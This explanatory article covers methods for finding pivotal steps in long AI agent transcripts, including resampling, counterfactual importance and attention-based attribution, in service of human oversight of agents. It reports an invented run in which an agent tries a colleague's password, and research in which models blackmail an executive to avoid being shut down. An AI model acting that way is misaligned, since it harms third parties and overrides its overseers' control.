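# Reviewing long AI agent transcripts by finding the pivotal steps

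## What is a pivotal step, and why read only part of a transcript?

Transcript review means reading the records of an AI agent's work to find out what the agent did and whether anything went wrong. An AI agent is a language model that can act through a surrounding program, called the harness. The harness gives the model a task, then runs the commands the model writes (its tool calls) and returns the results until the work ends. A run is one attempt at a task, and its transcript is the complete written record of the messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

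Much of a transcript is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Researchers divide transcripts into steps to analyse them, but the size of a step varies widely. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a model working on hard mathematics problems and treated each sentence as a step. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one at roughly three-quarters of an English word.) *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) studies agents and treats each turn, meaning each output of the agent, as a step. In the run it examined, the lead agent's turns averaged roughly 2,500 tokens. Ten steps are therefore about 220 words in the first study and about 19,000 in the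 second.

A pivotal step is one whose replacement would substantially change the later steps or the outcome. Transcripts have become too long to read in full, so one proposal is that people read the pivotal steps closely and skip most of the rest. A researcher can study a step's effect with rollouts, which are made by restarting the model from a chosen point and letting it run to the end. Rollouts from the same point will differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. With enough of them, the researcher can see where the run was likely to go from that point and how much a given step changed its course.

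### How much there is to read

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. There were too many for anyone to read them all, though each was short enough to read in full. Reviewers can no longer assume that a transcript will be that short. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which looked into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The single research evaluation that Pilditch and colleagues examined generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in sub-agents that the lead agent had given parts of the work.

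A person would need about 680 hours, or seventeen working weeks, to read that one run. Its thirteen million tokens are nearly ten million words, and Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?*, which pooled 190 studies, found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The estimate is probably too low, because code and error logs are slower to read than prose and a reviewer has to stop and think. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person would need about 34 years of full-time work to read them all. METR's team had six days on site and gave most of the reading to AI agents.

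Reviewers' hours do not grow with the volume of transcripts, a limit that Pilditch and colleagues call the "human attention bottleneck". A person or program therefore has to choose which parts of a transcript get close review, and this choice is called triage. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, used "triage" in the same sense, for a method that picks out "key decision points", among other evidence, for expert reviewers.

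### Three steps that could each be "the one that matters"

An invented run shows why the choice is harder than it sounds. A company asks an agent to speed up the program that prints its daily sales report. The agent must keep the output the same and must not access other people's accounts. The run lasts 30 turns and fails.

- **Turn 4.** The agent reads the manual, which is badly worded, and gets the sort order of the report wrong. The model nearly always falls for this wording. If a rollout from this point avoids the mistake at turn 4, it makes it at turn 5.
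- **Turn 11.** The agent gives up tuning the old program and starts a new one from scratch. This is a reasonable choice. But the old program had the right sort order built in, and the new one takes its order from turn 4.
- **Turns 18 and 19.** The agent opens a file of a colleague's passwords and tries one on a faster computer. The computer refuses it, and the agent goes back to its code.
- **Turn 30.** The final check fails, because the rows are in the wrong order.

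Turn 11 had the largest effect on what followed. Suppose that half of the rollouts pass the final check when the model does something else at that point, but only one in ten passes once it has begun the rewrite. That difference makes turn 11 the pivotal step. The failure began earlier, at turn 4, because the rewrite would have worked with the right sort order. But replacing turn 4 with another of the model's own attempts changes almost nothing, because the model makes the same misreading again. The misconduct is at turn 19, but the code and the result would have been the same without it. Turn 30 is only where a reader first notices that something is wrong.

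Pivotal steps, origins of failure and misconduct can fall at different turns because each depends on a different comparison. Reviewers find a pivotal step by comparing what the model wrote with what it might otherwise have written. To find the origin of a failure, they compare it with what a competent agent would have written there, which this model may hardly ever produce. To find misconduct, they compare an action with a rule, whether or not the action affected the run. The three can also coincide. If the agent had decided at turn 11 to steal a colleague's finished program, that turn would have been both a pivotal step and misconduct. How often this happens in real runs is an empirical question, and much of the case for reading only pivotal steps depends on the answer.

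Research on failed runs calls the origin of a failure the decisive error step. *CORRECT* (2025) formally defines a decisive error as a step in a failed run that, if replaced with a correct alternative, would have made the run succeed. The step to look for is the earliest such error. Keeping the old program at turn 11 might also have rescued the sales report, so turn 4 is the decisive error step only because it came first. The definition also assumes that the corrected run has one definite result, but a model restarted from the corrected step would succeed in some rollouts and fail in others.

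*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out physical experiments, uses a similar-sounding rule, which picks the first mistake that the agent never corrected and that left the run with no way to succeed. This rule gives a different answer for the sales report, because the run could still have succeeded after turn 4, and quite often would have, if the agent had stuck with the old program. Two careful reviewers could therefore name different turns while each following a published definition.

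In practice people settle such cases by judgement. Under the annotation guidelines in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of failures in teams of agents, annotators pick the one agent most responsible and then one mistaken turn by that agent. The guidelines allow "some subjectivity", and annotators discuss doubtful cases and vote on them. *SIRCA* (2026) uses finer labels to separate the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on, steps that exposed it and errors that the agent later corrected. It also has a label for a necessary action that the agent never took. Such omissions are awkward for reviewers who pick steps, because there may be no step to pick.

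A failure can also begin long before it becomes visible. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs in which human annotators marked the earliest decisive step. The median run continued for 48 steps after that step, and 28.4% of the runs continued for more than 100. Reviewers naturally tend to start at the failure and read backwards, which in runs like these means reading many steps before reaching the cause.

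The earliest mistake isn't always worth finding either. *ToolAnchor* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, looks for a turn where a different decision would have changed the course of the run. Its instructions warn against choosing the earliest error even if the agent recovered from it or it made no difference (the "First Mistake" trap), and against choosing the last step merely because it is last. This is close to searching for a pivotal step, but *ToolAnchor* also prefers turns where the different decision looks likely to improve the result.

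When an agent misbehaves, it is also hard to decide which steps to label harmful. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system for stopping dangerous actions before an agent carries them out, marks the "first hazard step", the earliest action that would by itself cause concrete harm, rather than one that only looks suspicious. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) likewise reserves its harmful label for steps that carry out an attack or are harmful in themselves, but acknowledges that the preparatory steps around them carry some risk. Labeling every step of a malicious run harmful would make the label useless for deciding when to intervene, but labeling only the final act would make the build-up look innocent. In the sales report run, trying the password at turn 19 is easy to label harmful, but reviewers could disagree about opening the file at turn 18.

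### Putting a number on how much a step changed

Of the three, the pivotal step is the one researchers can measure by experiment without first deciding what the agent should have done. Bogdan and colleagues take 100 rollouts that include a given sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, they keep only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They call the difference in final answers between the two groups the sentence's counterfactual importance. In their data, sentences that plan or backtrack tend to score high.

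The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Write P(a) for the share of rollouts that end in answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) for the share with it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

where the sum runs over all the answers. In words: someone expects the answers to arrive in the proportions Q, but they arrive in the proportions P, and the KL divergence is the extra surprise per answer, on average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the sentence changes nothing, P and Q are equal and the score is zero.

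For example, a question might have two possible answers that come up equally often without the sentence. If adding the sentence changes the split to 90/10, the score is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If the split changes only to 55/45, the score is about 0.005 nats, roughly a hundredth as large.

| Answers without the step | Answers with the step | KL divergence (nats) |
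|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 55/45 | 0.005 |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.51 |
| 50/50 | 10/90 | 0.51 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.37 |
| 94/6 | 99/1 | 0.06 |

A step that ruins a run scores exactly as high as one that rescues it, so a reviewer can use the score to find important steps but not to learn what happened in them. Turn 11 of the sales report, which cuts the chance of passing from 50% to 10%, scores 0.51. The order of the change also matters, since going from 90/10 to 50/50 scores 0.37, while the reverse scores 0.51. A shift of five percentage points scores more than ten times as high near certainty as it does near 50%. The score of 0.005 is hard to distinguish from no change, because in a sample of 100 rollouts, a true share of 50% will often come out as 45% or 55% by chance.

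### Triage as a reading budget

Suppose a run has n steps and the reviewer has time to read k of them. We can judge a method for choosing those k steps by its recall, which is the share of the real problems the reviewer finds, and by the total time and money the review takes. Random choice is the baseline. If each problem is visible in a single step and the reviewer recognises it on sight, reading k random steps will find k/n of the problems on average. A reviewer with time for 29 of 580 steps would find an average of 5%.

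Lawyers and medical researchers have worked with this trade-off for years, because they too face more documents than they can read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes a process in which a program learns from the reviewer's decisions which documents to put forward next. The aim is to reach a target recall while keeping review costs down. *Goldilocks* (2021) gives the usual measures. One is the share of the collection that people must read to reach the target. Another is how much less they read than if they had chosen documents at random. If a method reaches 95% recall, a common target in systematic reviews of research, after people have read 20% of the documents, it saves them from reading 75% of the collection. *Goldilocks* also counts the resources used to train the program that chooses the documents. Transcript triage also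 uses resources before anyone starts reading. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a 144-sentence solution takes more than 14,000 rollouts.

The comparison with documents makes the steps of a transcript seem somewhat easier to review separately than they are. A contract or a medical abstract mostly makes sense by itself, but METR found that snippets of agents' reasoning were hard to interpret without a good deal of the surrounding context. A reviewer therefore has to read more than k steps to understand k of them.

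The idea of selecting a few moments from an agent's behaviour predates language-model agents. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Amir and Amir, picks out the states in which the agent's choice of action had a large effect, because people cannot review every state. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) builds on this method. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets an explicit limit, such as a maximum length for a video of the highlights. These summaries were meant to show how an agent generally behaves, and they can do that well while omitting something the agent did once, whereas a search for misconduct must not miss such an action.

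A measure of recall therefore always needs to specify what the reviewer is trying to find. A reviewer of the sales report run who has time to read only one turn, and chooses turn 11, finds every pivotal step but misses the misreading that caused the failure and the attempt to use a colleague's password.

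## How does resampling measure what a step changes?

Counterfactual importance is the difference in final answers between rollouts with a sentence and rollouts without it. Researchers can measure it with a black-box method, which requires only that they can give the model a partly written chain of thought and let it continue. They don't need access to the model's internals.

Bogdan and colleagues developed the method on DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model with public weights. They first ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition math questions. They then picked ten hard problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence can change the result much on a problem the model always solves. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace (the chain of thought from a single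 attempt), for a total of 20.

### From rollouts to a score

The score depends on a filter that discards replacements meaning much the same as the original sentence. A small program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Bogdan and colleagues treated a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median for all the pairs in their data. About half of all replacements therefore pass the filter regardless of their meaning, and 0.8 doesn't mark a point where the meaning changes.

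A little algebra shows why the filter matters. Suppose the model would write a given step with probability p. Let W be its success rate after writing that step, O its success rate after writing something else, and B its success rate before it has written either. Then

B = pW + (1 − p)O

and so

W − B = (1 − p)(W − O).

An unfiltered comparison measures the left-hand side, and a filtered one measures W − O. If the model writes the step 80% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't, then B is 80%. The unfiltered comparison shows a gain of 10 percentage points, and the filtered one shows a gain of 50.

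Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) proved this relation in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* but still chose the unfiltered version. They call it the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, and compute it as the change in the share of rollouts that end in the trace's own final answer. They chose it partly because it is hard to decide when two steps really differ, and partly because the two versions measure different things. For example, a strong model might evaluate a long logical expression piece by piece and get the right answer from any starting point. Each piece is logically necessary but has an advantage of zero, because the model was going to write it anyway. The unfiltered version is therefore better for finding the moments when a run could have gone either way, while the filtered version is better for finding which ideas the result depended on.

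Du and colleagues also object to KL divergence itself. As the earlier table showed, it doesn't indicate whether a sentence raised or lowered the success rate, and shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. For example, a sentence that turns one wrong answer into another gets a positive score even if the success rate stays the same. The formula also divides by zero if an answer occurs without the sentence but never with it, so the researcher has to adjust the counts to get a finite score.

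### The sentence that turned 20 into 19

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 contributes only three because it is 0110 in binary and the leading zero isn't counted. Overlooking that zero gives the tempting but wrong answer of 5 × 4 = 20.

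In the correct trace, the model begins with the tempting method. It counts five digits, multiplies by four, and concludes by sentence 11 that the answer is 20. The share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 12, the model proposes checking the result by either converting the number or looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13, it suggests calculating the decimal value and then finding how many bits are needed to represent it. The success rate jumps at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

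The rest is mostly execution. The model calculates the number's decimal value, 419,430 (sentence 33). This lies between 2^18 = 262,144 and 2^19 = 524,288, so it needs 19 bits (sentence 41). The model then flags the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the arithmetic, and reaches the explanation about leading zeros in sentence 66.

A person reading this trace could reasonably have picked sentence 12, which contains the "But wait", sentence 41, which has the right answer, or sentence 42, where the contradiction becomes explicit. Bogdan and colleagues print five of the replacements that the model wrote for sentence 13. In one, the model starts converting digit by digit, writes the first 6 as 0110 and ends with a wrong answer. Two other failures begin with equally sensible remarks about converting the number. One of the two successes proposes converting to decimal first, which is the same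 idea as sentence 13. The model had already decided to check its work, but not which check to use. The filter is needed because a replacement with the same idea as the original sentence shows little about what would have happened without it.

A sentence can change later sentences as well as the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues used the same rollouts to measure how much a sentence raises or lowers the chance that a particular later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears. In another trace, the model is counting how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It gets 89 and writes that this seems a large difference. That sentence makes the model 32 percentage points more likely to announce a step-by-step recheck next. The trace still ends in a wrong answer, so a sentence can change much of the later work without correcting the final answer.

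### Forcing an early answer gives a different ranking

Earlier researchers often used a test that takes less compute than resampling. They interrupted the model after a sentence, made it answer immediately, and looked at how the answer changed from one sentence to the next. Bogdan and colleagues ran this test too, adding a phrase that introduces the final answer and sampling 100 answers at each position. They call the result forced-answer importance.

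To compare the two measures they had another model, GPT-4o, sort the sentences into eight types according to their job in the reasoning.

| Type | What the sentence does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | "I need the area of this field." |
| Plan generation | Chooses what to do next | "I'll split it into two triangles." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula | "A triangle is half base times height." |
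| Active computation | Calculates | "Half of 6 × 4 is 12." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or backtracks | "Wait, that side may be too short." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers results together | "So the two areas are 12 and 9." |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier work | "Let me redo that multiplication." |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "The answer is 21." |

Active computation was the most common type, at 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval at 20.1%, plan generation at 15.5% and uncertainty management at 14.0%.

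The forced-answer test ranks active computation as most important, while counterfactual importance ranks plan generation and uncertainty management above both computation and fact retrieval. The rankings differ because the forced-answer test makes the model answer immediately after a sentence, whereas resampling lets it keep reasoning. A model that has just decided to convert to decimal has not done the conversion yet, so its forced answer is no better than before, and the test credits the later sentence that finishes the calculation. With resampling, the model can carry out the plan, so the credit goes to the earlier decision that made the calculation almost inevitable. In the 66666 trace, the forced-answer test misses sentence 13 altogether.

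The resampling result is the more useful of the two for choosing what to read. Calculations make up a third of these traces, and if most of them follow from earlier decisions, a reader can skip many of them. The ranking held when Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same problems on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They also examined which earlier sentences the first model's attention focuses on, and what changes when they block that attention.

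The later experiment by Du and colleagues supports only half of this ranking. They used small Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems, treated paragraphs rather than sentences as steps, and called a step consequential if it moved the advantage by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. When the smallest model ran in its "thinking" mode, which produces long traces, the steps most often consequential in correct responses were uncertainty management and active computation. In incorrect responses, the most common type was the final answer itself, which suggests that the model sometimes gave a wrong answer that its earlier steps had not been leading to. Doubt and backtracking thus ranked high in both studies, while planning ranked high only in the first. The studies differ in models, step size and measure, and any of these could explain the different results.

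Even when a type of step scores highly on average, the type is a weak guide to the effect of an individual step. Du and colleagues show two steps from one geometry solution that both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and raise the possibility of a mistake. The first had no effect. The second, in which the model re-examines the coordinates of one point and finds a sign error, raised the chance of reaching the solution's final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

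Steps with a large effect were also rare. In the smallest model's ordinary responses to most of the problem sets, 1.8% of steps were consequential, compared with about 0.5% in its thinking mode. These counts are conservative because Du and colleagues discarded every jump they could not attribute to exactly one step. In 61% of the thinking-mode responses, the correct answer was already the more likely result at every point from the first step on, so there may be no single step that made those runs succeed.

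### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea. Like the misreading in the sales-report run, the idea can return a step later when the problem or the model's own earlier text leads the model back to it. The previous method's filter checks only the immediate replacement. If the idea returns two sentences later, the rollout still counts as one "without" the sentence, which makes the sentence look less important than the idea is.

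Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling each time the idea reappears in the trace. They resample from the position of the sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If that sentence is similar enough, they resample again from where it appears. They repeat this until a continuation contains nothing similar or they reach a set limit. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience.

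The same procedure yields a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It is again a KL divergence between answers with and without the sentence, but the "without" group now contains only rollouts in which nothing similar appears at that position or at any later one:

importance++ = KL( answers when the idea never appears ‖ answers with the sentence )

This comes closer to measuring what the idea contributes, but the experiment is less clean. In the original method, the researcher sorts rollouts only by their first new sentence and lets everything afterwards vary. In the stricter one, the researcher also sorts them by what happens later, and whatever kept the idea from returning may itself have changed the outcome. For example, if the sentence is a plan to threaten someone, rollouts in which no such plan ever appears will mostly be ones in which the model threatens nobody.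 Plans should therefore score fairly high largely because of how the rollouts are sorted.

### Does talk of survival cause blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on misbehaving agents. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that a new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that Johnson is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

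The experiment used four reasoning models: two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek's R1. For each model, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. A judge model sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Another labeller sorted the reasoning sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over someone, making plans or talking about self-preservation.

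Sentences of the last kind can be alarming, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Yet they had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For an outcome near 50/50, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that made plans scored higher, such as one proposing to email Johnson and threaten to reveal the affair. All the types had rather similar scores on the ordinary measure of counterfactual importance, and the difference appeared only when the analysis excluded ideas that came back.

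The selection just described partly explains the high score for plans. The low score for self-preservation is harder to attribute to the method. Selecting rollouts with no talk of survival should, if anything, favour runs in which the model accepts its fate, yet the outcomes barely changed. The labelling rules also counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score.

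The result doesn't explain why the models resorted to blackmail. Deleting a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in place, and a model could act on them without writing down a motive. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding about the sentences and do not claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part. For a reviewer, the result means that the most quotable sentence in a transcript may have had almost no effect on what the model did, though it could still be worth reading as a warning sign.

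### Why not simply edit the transcript?

Writing a replacement by hand would take much less computation than sampling until the model produces a suitable one. A researcher could insert "But is this ethical?" into the blackmail trace and see whether the threat disappears. Macar and colleagues tested whether such edits have the same effect as sentences the model wrote itself. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model at the same point and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

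In the blackmail scenario, and in a similar one about whistleblowing, the edits from outside mostly had little effect on the final outcome. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence from outside does not fit the text around it, so the model ignores or corrects it and carries on.

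They also had each insertion classified by its immediate effect on the text that followed. Here the picture is less one-sided.

| Scenario | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
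| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but changed its immediate plan almost equally often after either kind. On mathematics problems, it ignored resampled sentences more often, although a separate score for the average size of the local effect was still slightly higher for them (3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a sentence from outside the model fits in more easily.

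The comparison also mixes the source of an insertion with its relevance. One handwritten insertion is a generic "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to a far-fetched idea in the previous sentence. Some of resampling's advantage may come from relevance, which a careful human editor could also provide. Until someone separates the two effects, a failed edit is poor evidence that a step was unimportant.

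That caution applies to the test in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which replaces a step with a corrupted version and has the model continue from there. A step scores highly if corrupting it makes a successful run fail in repeated trials. On ten questions, pruning the reasoning raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, which suggests that many of the original steps were redundant. But a step can also get a low score because the model corrected the error. The test therefore measures how well a run survives a mistake more directly than it measures what the original step contributed.

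### What it costs

Resampling a trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 rollouts, one set of 100 per sentence and not two, because the set that begins after one sentence also begins before the next. If the continuations run as long as the original did, a rollout from the first sentence has 4,200 tokens still to write and one from the last has almost none, for an average of 2,100. The total is

144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens

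or about 7,200 times the length of the trace itself. Bogdan and colleagues needed something like 600 million tokens for their 20 traces on this estimate. The true figure depends on how long the rollouts run. A researcher can also save some of the cost by stopping once the model has settled on an answer; Bogdan and colleagues left out of their analysis all sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

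The number of tokens to generate grows with the square of the length, since a trace twice as long has twice as many sentences and twice as much text to regenerate after each one. A transcript of a million tokens, cut into sentences of the same size, would take about 1.7 trillion tokens. Cutting it into turns of 2,500 tokens would reduce this to 20 billion, which is still 20,000 times the length of the transcript. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to analysis after the fact than to live monitoring. They expect that choosing more carefully where to resample would reduce the computation substantially.

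### How noisy the scores are

A hundred rollouts sounds like a lot, but it gives a fairly blurred picture. If the true success rate from some point is V and the researcher samples W independent rollouts, the variance of the estimate is V(1 − V)/W, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) sets out. It is largest when V is one half. With 100 rollouts the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is then 5 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of

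√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, so a measured difference of 10 points could easily be nothing.

Filtering makes this worse by shrinking the replacement group. The next table keeps the number of rollouts with the sentence at 100 and the success rate near 50%, and varies how many replacements pass the filter.

| Replacements that pass the filter | Standard error of the difference |
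|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points |
| 50 | 9 points |
| 20 | 12 points |
| 10 | 17 points |

The problem is greatest for sentences that the model nearly always writes, because few of the resampled replacements differ from the original in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

KL divergence can't be negative, so chance errors push it up rather than cancelling out. When a sentence has no effect and there are two equally likely answers, two sets of 100 rollouts will show an average divergence of about 0.01 nats, twice the score for a real shift from 50% to 55%. With only 20 replacements left after filtering, the average rises to about 0.03. This bias makes the ranking of sentence types that Bogdan and colleagues found more believable. Computation sentences have fewer replacements with a different meaning than planning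 sentences do, so noise should inflate computation scores more, but planning sentences still scored higher.

Scores for single sentences can be unreliable even when averages over many sentences are sound, and a reviewer deciding which step to read needs the single scores. Du and colleagues calculated how large a change must be for a comparison to detect it four times out of five. With 50 rollouts at each point, the number they used, the change must be at least 28 percentage points in the worst case. By the same formula, it must be at least about 20 points with 100 rollouts. Detecting a 10-point change would take 392 rollouts at each point, nearly four times as many as Bogdan and colleagues used.

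Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a trace of 144 sentences in which nothing mattered would still produce about seven. Du and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their rollouts in half, flagging steps with one half and testing them on the other. Of the steps flagged by simply comparing neighbouring points, only 10% to 36% passed the second test, depending on the model and the outcome tracked. The lowest figures came from the long thinking-mode traces, which most resemble the transcripts people would want to triage.

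Their remedy is to pool neighbouring steps. In most traces the success rate stays roughly level for a while and then jumps, so they divide the trace into level stretches and compare each with the next. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts each provides 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a change of 10 percentage points. The second half of the rollouts confirmed 97% to 99% of the steps flagged this way. Pooling requires no extra sampling, so it or a similar method is probably worth adopting for anyone who uses resampling to direct reviewers.

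Pooling gives misleading results when the success rate changes gradually. In simulations where the rate rose evenly over ten steps, the method attributed the change to a single step in 67% of cases. Du and colleagues found signs of this kind of steady change in 13% of thinking-mode traces. Changes that are gradual in a looser sense are common. In 59% of the cases where the thinking model ended with a wrong answer, no single step accounted for even half of the shift towards that answer. Macar and colleagues saw a similar slow drift in an experiment where a hidden hint biased a model's answers.

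Pooling across runs instead of within one also reduces noise. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to invite job candidates to interview. For each résumé, they generated 500 traces for each of four candidate names, took one rollout from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They could then estimate effects of a few percentage points. On one résumé, remarking that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. A single trace with 100 rollouts per sentence would be too noisy to detect an effect of that size. But the estimate is an average for a kind of sentence over many runs, so a reviewer with one transcript learns which kinds of remarks tend to matter, not whether a remark mattered in that transcript.

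## Can attention or cheaper attribution find the same steps?

Resampling one 144-sentence trace requires generating about 30 million tokens, so researchers have looked for methods that work on text the model has already written. Most of these methods use forward passes, in which a model processes a finished text once and calculates, at each position, how likely every possible next token was. A forward pass is much quicker than a rollout of the same length because the model writes nothing new.

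### Receiver heads

A language model predicts each token by combining information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each one contributes. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so one head may spread its attention over the whole text while another concentrates on a few places.

Bogdan and colleagues expected important sentences to attract attention from much later in the trace. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, they averaged the weights between tokens to get one figure for every pair of sentences. They then gave each sentence a score for each head, which was the average attention it received from sentences at least four sentences later. The gap kept close neighbours from dominating the score.

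A head that concentrates on a few sentences gives them very high scores and gives the rest low ones. Kurtosis measures how peaked such a list is:

kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / variance²

The fourth power makes extreme scores count for much more than ordinary ones. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A head that divided all its attention equally among 10 of 100 sentences would have a kurtosis of about 8, and one that attended to only one sentence would have a kurtosis of about 98. Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis, and a sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from them.

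Some heads play this role consistently. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems in half and calculated each head's kurtosis separately for each half, the results correlated at .67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. But the correlation among randomly chosen heads was .45, so most of that agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

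These heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and very little to calculations. The same three types received the most attention in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though the differences were clearest with the top 64 heads instead of the top 16. The attention results only partly match the resampling results, where plans and doubts scored high but self-checks scored low. A reviewer who followed receiver heads would therefore read many passages where the model rechecks its work and changes nothing.

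Switching off 512 receiver heads cut the first model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads, the gap was four points, well within the margin of error. The experiment suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads for solving problems, but it doesn't test whether the sentences they attend to matter more than other sentences.

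The method is attractive because it needs little compute. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use receiver heads to help choose sentences to delete from published reasoning traces, so that competitors learn less by training on them. They identify the heads once for each model, and after that each trace needs a single forward pass. They also had two models score the same 128 mathematics traces. The two rankings had a correlation of .70, but the models' top-five lists shared only about half their entries. This disagreement matters because a reviewer would read only the top of the ranking.

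### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention suppression tests whether a later sentence depends on an earlier one, which high attention alone doesn't prove. Bogdan and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and ran the same text through the model again. They measured the KL divergence between the new and original predictions at each later token, then averaged its logarithm over each later sentence.

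Doing this for every sentence produces a matrix with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later sentence. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 such pairs, and covering them takes 145 forward passes, one with nothing blocked and one for each blocked sentence.

In the trace about the number 66666, Bogdan and colleagues pick out five strong links.

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
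| 12 → 43 | Proposes checking the answer of 20 bits | Notes that the new method gives 19 |
| 43 → 65 | Notes that the new method gives 19 | Asks why the two answers differ |
| 12 → 66 | Proposes checking, perhaps for a leading zero | Suggests that leading zeros don't count |
| 32 → 46 | Finishes calculating the decimal value | Decides to check the calculations |
| 32 → 59 | Finishes calculating the decimal value | Concludes that the value seems correct |

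The links make sense to a human reader. A leading zero comes up in sentence 12 and again in sentence 66, where the model uses it to explain the discrepancy. A reader could use the matrix to trace that explanation back to sentence 12 without reading everything in between.

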